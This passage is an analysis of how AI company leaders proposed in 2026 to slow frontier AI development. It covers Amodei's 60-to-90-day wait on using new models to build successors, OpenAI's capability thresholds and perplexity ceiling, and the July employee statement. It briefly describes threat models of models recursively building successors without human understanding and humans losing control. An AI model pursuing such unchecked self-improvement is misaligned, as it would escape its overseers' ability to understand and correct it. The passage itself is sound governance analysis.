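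The speed limit is the most novel part. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. At the ordinary end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data or to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks that AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it happen. To draw a line between the two, he suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

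A 60-day wait delays research by less than 60 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model. In an invented case, a company needs 180 days to build its next model with help from model A, 120 days with the better model B, and 80 days with C. It has just finished B. Without a waiting period, it builds C in 120 days. With a 60-day wait, it uses A for the first 60 days and completes a third of the job, then finishes the rest with B in 80 days. C arrives after 140 days, 20 days later than it would have without the wait. The next model, D, takes 100 days instead of 80, which is another 20-day delay.

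The example also shows why Amodei likens the rule to a control rod, the device that keeps a nuclear reaction from speeding up out of control. Twenty days is a sixth of the time C would have taken, but a quarter of the time D would have taken. A fixed wait adds proportionally more time when models improve one another faster. If new models didn't speed up research at all, the wait wouldn't delay progress.

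It is uncertain how much time this would add. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. That is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The estimate uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group's own analysis, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), estimates the effect of applying a wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027. This would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of results come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.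 They do suggest that if Amodei wants a year or more, most of it has to come from a much longer wait or from the fifth principle.

Amodei had suggested two methods for that principle, pacing the frontier, in September. A law could limit the computing power that companies use for capability research, or it could block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds run by a qualified agency, because they reward a company for making its models safer instead of only slowing it down. Parekh notes that thresholds, together with the power to block training, come close to a licence to train. An agency could stop a company from training a model even if the model posed no imminent danger. Parekh considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay and the one that got the least attention.

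*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal act should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". He would let states go further in most areas, and obeying the federal act would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### Amodei's answers to the seven questions

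| Point of comparison | Amodei's answer by the end of November | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| What slows? | Improvement in the best models, and the use of new models to build later ones | Whether progress that passes inspection slows at all |
| By how much? | A wait of 60 to 90 days per model; he hopes for a year or two in total | The overall rate he would accept |
| What triggers it? | For the plan, faster progress and the Hugging Face attack; for a block, capability that outruns safety | What counts as "significantly greater" capability or a matching safeguard |
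| Who else must act? | Nobody for evaluators; other companies and governments for limits on speed | How far Anthropic would slow if its rivals didn't |
| Who decides? | Congress writes the rules and a qualified agency applies them | How the agency would settle disputes among experts about risk |
| How do others check? | Embedded evaluators and compulsory tests | How to check compliance in China |
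| What ends it? | For each model, the end of the wait or adequate safeguards | When pacing as a whole would end |

Part 2, published in November, is far more definite about who decides than the September essay, which called for companies to coordinate with government support. Part 2 describes the same step as governments and industry working together "to govern the pace of AI", and puts an agency in charge of the limits. Anyone who endorsed the plan in September did so before this change.

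Without the word "pace" and its synonyms, his proposal is roughly that an agency should prevent companies from training, using or selling models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities, and that companies should wait two or three months before using a new model to help build the next. Apart from the wait, this wouldn't require a company to slow down if its safety work kept up with its research. In September he had written that the industry must slow down, without any such condition. The two positions are consistent if he thinks that no company's safety work is keeping up at present, which is a fair reading of his reasons. But a rival who disagreed about that could support the same law and expect it to change very little.

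Amodei's commitment to pacing is mostly conditional on others acting too. Anthropic had earlier argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*) but would not produce the wider public deliberation that is missing. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. So the condition isn't absolute, but people outside the company can't tell from his essays how long a delay he would accept alone.

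### From January to November

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, Amodei complained that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. According to Puel, he regarded slowing or stopping AI as fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Semafor summed up his advice as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, with chip export controls, safety research and transparency rules. But he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*), and that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors.

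By June, Amodei wanted more than transparency. *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside testers would examine powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block deployment of any model that failed. Amodei said he had previously supported only transparency laws because a law written before the risks were clear might have missed the real ones. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws alarmed governments and banks, had convinced him that the risks had arrived. He added that the most powerful systems might one day, perhaps soon, be more like nuclear materials than aircraft and need stronger measures, but he wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

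Anthropic was more open to slowing down that month than Amodei was in his essay. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. Scientific American reported that the company had in mind a global mechanism loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, in which the leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told the magazine that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic's statement alone couldn't prove Giansiracusa wrong, because a company can want the option to pause without ever wanting to use it. Three months later Amodei called for slowing down immediately,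 and in November he called for a law that could stop training as well as release.

Amodei rejected a pause in 2023, and he says his recommendation has changed since then because circumstances have changed, while his rule has stayed the same. He says he always asked what anyone would do with the extra time, and that his answer is different now because of today's models. He offered this explanation three years later, so it is weak evidence that he was applying that rule all along.

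The June essay is better evidence, because he wrote it before the circumstances changed. In it he said that more dangerous systems might call for harsher measures. By his account, progress accelerated over the summer and the Hugging Face attack happened, and in the autumn he proposed harsher measures. Someone who read the essay in June could have predicted that he would move this way, though not how quickly.

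His January argument doesn't fit as neatly. If slowing down was impossible because autocracies wouldn't join in, neither faster progress nor an accident at OpenAI makes them more likely to. Some part of the rule itself must have changed. In the November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is still that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he no longer applies this to slowing down. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now argues the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills meant to do the latter. He seems to have changed his estimate of how much of its lead America can safely give up. He also says he has "become convinced" in recent months that investing in risk prevention is not enough without a slower pace, so he doesn't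 claim to have held the same view throughout. His move from September's two methods to capability thresholds is also a change of view, and the reason for it concerns incentives rather than events.

### Critics who want him to go further

The AI Futures Project supports much of the November framework. Lifland backs risk assessment, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and the government's power to block models. He is also enthusiastic about waiting periods, though he would make them longer. He disagrees about how much time the world needs. His group thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, the group thinks the United States probably can't slow down for long enough without an international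 agreement. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would be enough, though he acknowledges that Amodei never says so outright.

The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, it would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's advice. They differ most at the start, when Lifland would pause before negotiating and Amodei would negotiate while continuing to build at a reduced pace.

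Amodei objects to a pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, the world would lose AI's benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This exception doesn't quite answer the AI Futures Project, which claims that safe superintelligence would take many years, not that it is impossible. Someone could accept that claim and still believe companies can build AI safely, so Amodei's condition for stopping would not be met. Deciding between the two positions requires knowing how long alignment research will take, but Amodei's "year or two" is a hope about how much a short delay could achieve, not a forecast of when the research will be finished.

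Amodei and Lifland's group also disagree about compute caps. The group would limit the computing power companies use for AI research, while Amodei prefers to block models that are too capable for their safeguards. He has a good reason, since a cap restricts careful and careless companies alike. But his method requires someone to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, which is harder for a regulator than measuring computing power. Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Two experts with the same test results could disagree about whether a company may proceed.

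Mowshowitz objects to an assumption behind the whole proposal. Amodei writes that developers can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment, which holds that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. He grants that this is true for most problems with today's systems, but says that Amodei asserts it about more powerful ones without arguing for it. He made a related complaint in January in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accusing Amodei of labelling more worried people "quasi-religious" instead of engaging with their arguments, and of considering only modest gains in capability.

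The assumption matters because Anthropic's strategy depends on it. In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic shows that safe practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, so rivals who copy them also join a race to superintelligence without becoming safe enough. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits "a real tension", since the leading company has the most influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He accepts that a company could improve its rivals' practices without leading,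 though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to insist on being first.

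## What did the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorse, and who did not join?

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all replied to Amodei's essay within nine hours, but their endorsements differed. Altman promised to copy one specific measure. Hassabis accepted the general direction but did not endorse the details. Musk wrote that Amodei was right but did not say what he was right about.

### Altman's two September statements

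*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes all four sentences of Altman's first reply. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote "we will do the same", which is the only commitment in the reply. He also said more would follow soon.

That commitment may be narrower than Anthropic's. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) says Anthropic is giving its evaluators the right to publish what they find. Altman mentioned access but not publication. Ordinary employees can read a great deal inside a company but publish almost none of it, so evaluators could have "employee-like access" and still tell the public nothing.

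Altman gave a longer explanation two days later. Bloomberg's report, which ran in Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), noted that he was echoing Amodei's language, but he also defined the term. Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as writing that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", and that progress would continue to be rapid. Pacing would mean deliberately accepting a slower pace than OpenAI could otherwise manage, because safety work involves real trade-offs. He thought those trade-offs worth making and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

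The baseline here is the fastest pace OpenAI could manage, not last year's pace, so the company could meet this definition and still speed up every year. Amodei also expected progress to seem fast, so the two men may mean the same thing, but neither gave a rate in September.

Altman named two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong. Humanity could lose control of its future to AI, which also worries Amodei, or too few people could gain extraordinary power. On the second danger, he warned against one person or company using a powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. A rule that held every company at its present position would protect whichever company was ahead, so someone who fears concentrated power has a reason to oppose it even if they want AI to slow down. Altman didn't draw that conclusion himself, and wrote only of a "narrow middle path" on which no single lab or country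 gains outsized power.

He also argued that AI companies' earlier safety policies dealt mainly with releasing finished models and too little with what happens during development. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before large runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, when it expects a run to make the model significantly more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce them.

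How much this slows OpenAI depends on who judges the safety case. If the team that wants to start the run also approves the safety case, the delay may last only as long as it takes to write one. Outsiders who could reject it would have something closer to the power to block training that Amodei later proposed. Altman said he was "excited by ideas like independent auditors" but did not say that auditors could stop a run.

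Altman and Amodei openly differed over what has to happen first. Amodei had asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without breaking competition law. Altman welcomed a federal framework but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*. The full sentence is about beginning "the work of providing this confidence", meaning public confidence that American companies will act responsibly, so it is less bold than it sounds beside Amodei's position. A company can start that work by writing safety cases and letting auditors in. A rival could hold Altman to those steps, but would struggle to hold him to any particular reduction in speed.

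The framework Altman welcomed would set "consistent" safety requirements. Like Amodei's "unchecked", that word can mean two things, and Altman's sentence fits both. Requirements could be consistent across companies, which hardly anyone opposes, or across states, which would mean that federal law overrides stricter state laws. Amodei opposes broad federal override, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him.

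### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Over the autumn Altman shifted his emphasis from evaluators towards shared rules. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt common standards for frontier AI. In October he presented three proposals that the industry had been discussing to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, so the companies had not yet settled on one. On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his five principles for a law, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal.

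OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* starts from the premise that AI should give people more power over their lives and leave them in charge of the future. Altman and Brockman treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They propose two principles. First, such limits should exist and should evolve. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman explaining that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human abilities grow. Second, a company should have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" to go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

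The second principle is very similar to the capability thresholds that Amodei chose the same day, but his plan has no counterpart to the first. Amodei wants to control how fast models improve and on what conditions. Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far models may exceed people at any one time, which makes OpenAI's proposal more restrictive in that respect.

A ceiling requires a measure. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", and which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word at a time (strictly, one word or part of a word) and records the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

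perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gave the correct words in a three-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of its inverse, 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities and has a lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would appear as a perplexity that models could not get below.

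Perplexity takes little computation to measure and is hard to improve by coaching a model for an exam, so it's attractive for comparing companies. They would have to use the same passages, divided into words in the same way, and make sure that no model had seen them in training. Perplexity is less suitable for a limit "relative to people". Language models overtook people at guessing the next word years ago, well before anyone thought of them as superintelligent, so a regulator couldn't use the human score to decide where to set the limit. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's safety cases cover, can also make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became considerably more dangerous.

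Altman and Brockman don't intend the limits to depend on perplexity alone. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

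Downes has a point about the first principle, since a limit that moves whenever confidence increases might never restrict anyone. He is less persuasive about the second. A company that couldn't demonstrate adequate safeguards would have to stop at the threshold, which is a real restriction provided someone other than the company judges the demonstration. Altman and Brockman haven't said who that would be. They say they want common rules because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, and that OpenAI bore "a real competitive cost" when it paused some training and testing in September.

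Their proposal also makes the antitrust question harder to put off, because developers can write safety cases without anyone's permission but might need it to cap capability jointly. Constantin pointed out in September that the EU has no waiver to offer. It abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and the only informal protection it has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

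### What Altman thought before

In the May 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year. They also wrote that the public should democratically decide the limits and goals of superintelligent systems, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

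Three years later, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration. In July 2026 he was presenting AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*). The attack on Hugging Face that month seems to have changed his emphasis. He said afterwards that companies "may have to pace" development to give society time to adapt. When a reporter in Washington asked whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House, he said he "wouldn't use the word" but accepted a need to pace (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*).

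By September, Altman was describing pacing as deliberately going slower than was possible, which amounts to deceleration if the baseline is the fastest possible pace. He had moved from "may have to" to "need to" during the summer, and in the autumn he moved from talking about evaluators to talking about thresholds. Compared with 2023, though, the November proposal looks more like a return to an old idea, except that it would limit the level of capability instead of its yearly growth.

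OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had gone further than Altman before Amodei's essay came out. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki was writing for himself. Altman, who runs the company with him, later adopted Pachocki's measure, but Altman's statements don't include this reason for slowing soon.

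### Hassabis accepts the direction

Hassabis didn't say which details still needed work. They could have ranged from who pays the evaluators to whether a slowdown can work without China. He also made no promise about evaluators, and may not have had the authority to make one. Kavukcuoglu had been running Google DeepMind since August, and a commitment to let outsiders into the lab would have to come from him or from Alphabet.

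Earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought he would. On a panel there with Amodei, he said that a somewhat slower pace would help society get the transition right, but that slowing down would require coordination.

This commitment applies only if everyone pauses, which is about as demanding a condition as one can imagine. Hassabis's answer in Davos leaves open what he would do if only some developers paused, for example if American companies were ready to slow and Chinese companies weren't. That scenario is much more likely than the one he was responding to. His September reply narrows the gap slightly, because he endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan, and its first two steps don't need China. But Amodei was asking for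 less than a pause, so Hassabis could endorse that direction without relaxing his condition for a pause.

Hassabis has been more specific about testing. In July he called for a US-led standards body to test new frontier models for national security threats, according to TechNews' *監管前沿 AI 刻不容緩，Demis Hassabis 籲美國設立獨立標準機構* (2026), a Taiwanese report. He also wanted international regulators to act at once. Such testing would come before any slowdown and needn't cause one. His position is close to that of Amodei, who had proposed outside tests with a government power to block deployment a month earlier. It is unclear whether Hassabis's body could do more than publish a bad result.

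On 1 December Hassabis shared a post by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called the regulation and governance of AI very important. According to the headline of 新浪网's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), a Chinese report that still gives his old job title, he called for countries to manage AI's risks together. That fits what he said in January and July. Altman's statements changed a good deal over 2026, but Hassabis has wanted coordination first throughout, and his September reply is consistent with that.

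### Musk's three words

Musk wrote "Dario is right" in reply to a social media post in which Amodei announced the essay. In the post, which TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reproduces, Amodei made several separate claims: that the AI industry should slow down, that he had a three-part plan for this, and that Anthropic was committing by itself to give evaluators permanent access.

Musk could have been agreeing with any of these. If he meant that the industry should slow down, he shares that aim with Amodei but may have quite different measures in mind. If he meant the plan, he has accepted all three of its steps. He could also have meant only that the risks are as serious as Amodei thinks, which requires no action from anyone. TechRadar wrote that Amodei, Altman and Musk had "all apparently aligned" in calling for development to slow. "Apparently" is appropriate because Musk's reply supports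 alignment only on that aim.

Altman promised that OpenAI would "do the same" about evaluators, and people can check whether it has. Musk's sentence, however, is about Amodei, and it would still be true if SpaceXAI ignored every measure in the essay.

Musk was probably sincere about the danger, given his earlier views. In 2014 he said of AI, "We are summoning the demon," as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls, and in 2023 he signed the pause letter. But he founded an AI company within months of signing, so his worries about AI are a poor guide to how fast he will build it. When employees of the leading developers published a joint statement on pacing in July, his company, SpaceX, was the only developer "conspicuously missing", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its employees may have disagreed with the statement, feared for their jobs,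 or never heard from the organizers.

### Microsoft and Meta

Kanchwala reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, joined shortly after the others with a post welcoming "deliberate pacing" for the sake of AI alignment. Amodei gave the same purpose. The word "deliberate" adds little, since pacing is normally intentional. Because Microsoft builds its own models and is also a large investor in OpenAI, Nadella could be describing what Microsoft will do, what he hopes OpenAI will do, or what he would like from the industry in general.

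The evidence for Meta concerns its employees, some of whom were among the more than 1,200 people who had signed the July statement, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A web summary of the statement, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, quotes one signatory, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, who thinks AI systems may be improving themselves within a few years. They regard deliberate pacing as a heavy-handed tool that the world may never need, but that nobody could safely invent during a crisis. They want any framework to rest on evidence instead of arbitrary thresholds.

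The comment is more cautious about pacing than anything Amodei or Altman wrote in the autumn. Both now favour capability thresholds, and the Meta researcher would presumably want to know how those were chosen. Still, this is one person's view, and a vice-president doesn't set company policy by signing a statement. Mark Zuckerberg, who does set Meta's policy, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made openly available. He was writing about release, more than a year before Amodei's essay, so his remark wasn't a response to it.

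### The Chinese government and Chinese companies

The Chinese government criticized the calls for a slowdown within days. TechRadar reports that Beijing described them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

Guo commented on how Americans talk about China and took no position on how fast AI should improve, so coverage that treats the comments as China rejecting a slowdown goes beyond what Guo said. Amodei had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger, and he wanted to keep export controls while seeking cooperation. A government could object to all that and still be willing to discuss limits on AI, or it could be using the insult as an excuse to avoid the subject.

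They tell us even less about Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Remarks from 2025 show that people at these companies talk about AI in different ways. In September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was working toward artificial superintelligence. In November, a senior DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, said he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society and that technology companies would have to defend the public as machines took over people's jobs. Neither was talking about pace, and both spoke long before Amodei's essay. But there is no more reason to assume that Chinese companies share the Foreign Ministry's view, or one another's, than to assume that Meta shares Donald Trump's. Trump rejected a slowdown that same week to keep America's lead over China.

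This matters for Amodei's third step and Hassabis's condition in Davos because both depend on what happens in China. An agreement between governments could bind Chinese companies whatever they think. Without one, each company would decide for itself whether to slow down.

### What silence can tell us

It's tempting to score a company that hasn't replied as opposed, or to assume that it would have objected if it disagreed. Whether silence is evidence depends on how often supporters and opponents would each stay silent. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking a company equally likely to support pacing or to oppose it. She estimates that 60% of supporters would say nothing in public, along with 70% of opponents. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent company supports pacing is

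(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 46%.

The analyst started at 50%, so she has learned almost nothing. Silence would be informative if supporters had a strong reason to speak. If 10% of supporters and 90% of opponents would keep quiet, the probability of support would fall to 10%. A roll-call vote comes close to this, because everyone receives the same question and knows that others will notice an abstention.

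Amodei's September essay, by contrast, was addressed to everybody, and other executives could reply or not. Many supporters had reasons to keep quiet. Lawyers might advise against publicly discussing joint limits on output, and an American company might not want to contradict the president. A Chinese company that endorsed Amodei's plan would have been contradicting its own government and backing an author who favours restricting its supply of chips. For Chinese developers the two percentages may be almost equal, in which case their silence is almost no evidence either way.

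The same reasoning applies to what a leader leaves out. Musk didn't say who should enforce a slowdown, but his statement was only three words long. Altman and Brockman didn't say either, and their omission is more telling because they were proposing rules for the whole industry and had room to name an enforcer. It suggests that OpenAI hadn't decided, or preferred not to say.

### The five leaders on the seven points

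The table compares the five leaders who had endorsed pacing by the start of December. "Stated" means the leader gave at least a partial answer, "implied" means the answer follows from something else the leader said or endorsed, and "unstated" marks an empty cell. An endorsement of Amodei's essay counts only as support for its central claim, that progress at the frontier should slow, because someone could hardly endorse the essay without accepting that claim. The entries for Musk and Nadella are each based on one short post, so a fuller statement from either could fill several cells.

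| Point of comparison | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis | Musk | Nadella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What slows? | Stated: improvement in the best models, and their use to build later ones | Stated: frontier capability, including how far it exceeds people's | Implied: frontier progress | Implied: frontier progress | Implied: AI development |
| By how much? | Stated: 60 to 90 days per model, and he hopes for a year or two in total | Implied: below the fastest possible pace, but still rapid | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
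| What triggers it? | Stated: this summer's faster progress, and capability that outruns safety | Stated: reaching a capability threshold without enough safeguards | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Who else must act? | Stated: nobody for evaluators; companies and governments for limits on speed | Stated: nobody to begin with; every frontier lab for shared limits | Implied: every company and country, at least for a pause | Unstated | Unstated |
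| Who decides? | Stated: Congress and a qualified agency | Stated: the labs by agreement, and ultimately society | Implied: a standards body led by the US | Unstated | Unstated |
| How do others check? | Stated: embedded evaluators and compulsory tests | Stated: embedded evaluators and independent auditors | Stated: tests by the standards body | Unstated | Unstated |
| What ends it? | Stated: the end of the wait, or adequate safeguards | Stated: proof of safeguards at each threshold | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

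Of the 35 cells, 14 contain stated answers, 6 contain implied answers and 15 are empty. Musk and Nadella account for 12 of the empty cells and Hassabis for the other 3. The "consensus" of September was agreement on the first row, the only one in which all five leaders have an answer, and three of those answers are implied.

Amodei and Altman are the only two leaders who have given enough answers to compare properly. Both want to slow the growth of frontier capability, would act when it gets ahead of safeguards, accept embedded evaluators, and would let a company proceed once it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. This agreement is substantive and goes further than in September, when they shared little beyond accepting evaluators and using the same verb. It's unclear whether they fully agree on what to slow, because Altman hasn't said whether he would accept a waiting period before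 a company uses a new model to build the next one. Only Amodei has given figures, so it's impossible to compare how much each would slow down.

The table shows two conflicts between them. The milder one is about who else must act. Amodei thinks some useful coordination needs legal permission, and Altman thinks companies can start without it, but Amodei also started on evaluators without waiting for anyone. The more serious conflict is about who decides. Suppose a company reaches a threshold and claims its safeguards are sufficient, and the evaluators in its offices disagree. Under Amodei's law, an agency would settle the matter and could forbid the company to continue training. Under OpenAI's proposal, the companies would have agreed in advance that the safeguards must be sufficient, but nobody in particular would have the authority to say that they weren't.

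Hassabis matches Amodei on outside testing, and probably on having some official body run it. His condition that every country must act is stricter than Amodei's, but he attached it to a pause, which Amodei rejects, so the two answers don't strictly conflict. Musk matches Amodei on at least one of the seven points and possibly on all of them, depending on what he thinks Amodei is right about.

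## What do the jointly signed statements commit developers to?

A reader comparing separate posts and essays has to decide whether different sentences express the same position. A jointly signed statement makes this easier because every signatory has accepted the same words. But the signatories may still understand those words differently, and the statement contains only what all of them would accept, which may be much less than some of them want.

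Two texts from 2026 are directly relevant to pacing. Employees of AI companies published a statement in July, and the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay.

### The employees asked for tools

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement, had 1,171 signatories by its website's count, slightly fewer than the 1,200 or more in Nolan's report. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow all frontier development at once. The signatories therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical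 and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

The statements don't list the tools. Technical tools might include ways to check how much computing power a rival uses for research, and governance tools might include a treaty or an exemption from competition law.

The tools would only make it possible to slow down later, so the government could grant the whole request without any company slowing down. The signatories also promise nothing themselves, since they ask only the government to act.

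This makes the phrase "pace the frontier" harder to interpret. Amodei signed the statement in July and used the phrase again in September, when he wanted the industry to actually slow down. Altman then wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", two months after his chief scientist had signed a text with almost the same words in its title. The July signatures do not amount to support for the September essay, because the signers asked only for the tools to slow down.

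### Who signed, and what they added

Senior people from rival companies signed, including Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Amodei is the only chief executive among the first twenty names on the list. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg aren't among those twenty, and they probably didn't sign, since the list seems to begin with the most prominent people.

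A chief executive's missing signature is weak evidence that they opposed the request. The organizers presented it as a statement by employees, and a chief executive might have left it unsigned to avoid committing the company. Pachocki's signature doesn't commit OpenAI.

Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, which vary widely. The Meta vice-president who thinks the world may never need pacing is among the most cautious about it. Zhao worries that AI is progressing faster than society may be ready for, but asks for "responsibility and thoughtfulness" in developing it rather than a slower pace. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, values pacing itself because it gives people time to understand how AI is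 changing society. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

Gao and the Meta vice-president both want the government to help build the tools, which is substantive agreement on one action. But if the tools already existed, Gao would presumably want to use them, while the vice-president might not. The count of 1,171 signatures doesn't show how many signatories hold each view.

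### The White House accord

Trump's administration calls the second text the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted it on Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it is two pages long, including a page of signatures. This explains why *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it a one-page pact.

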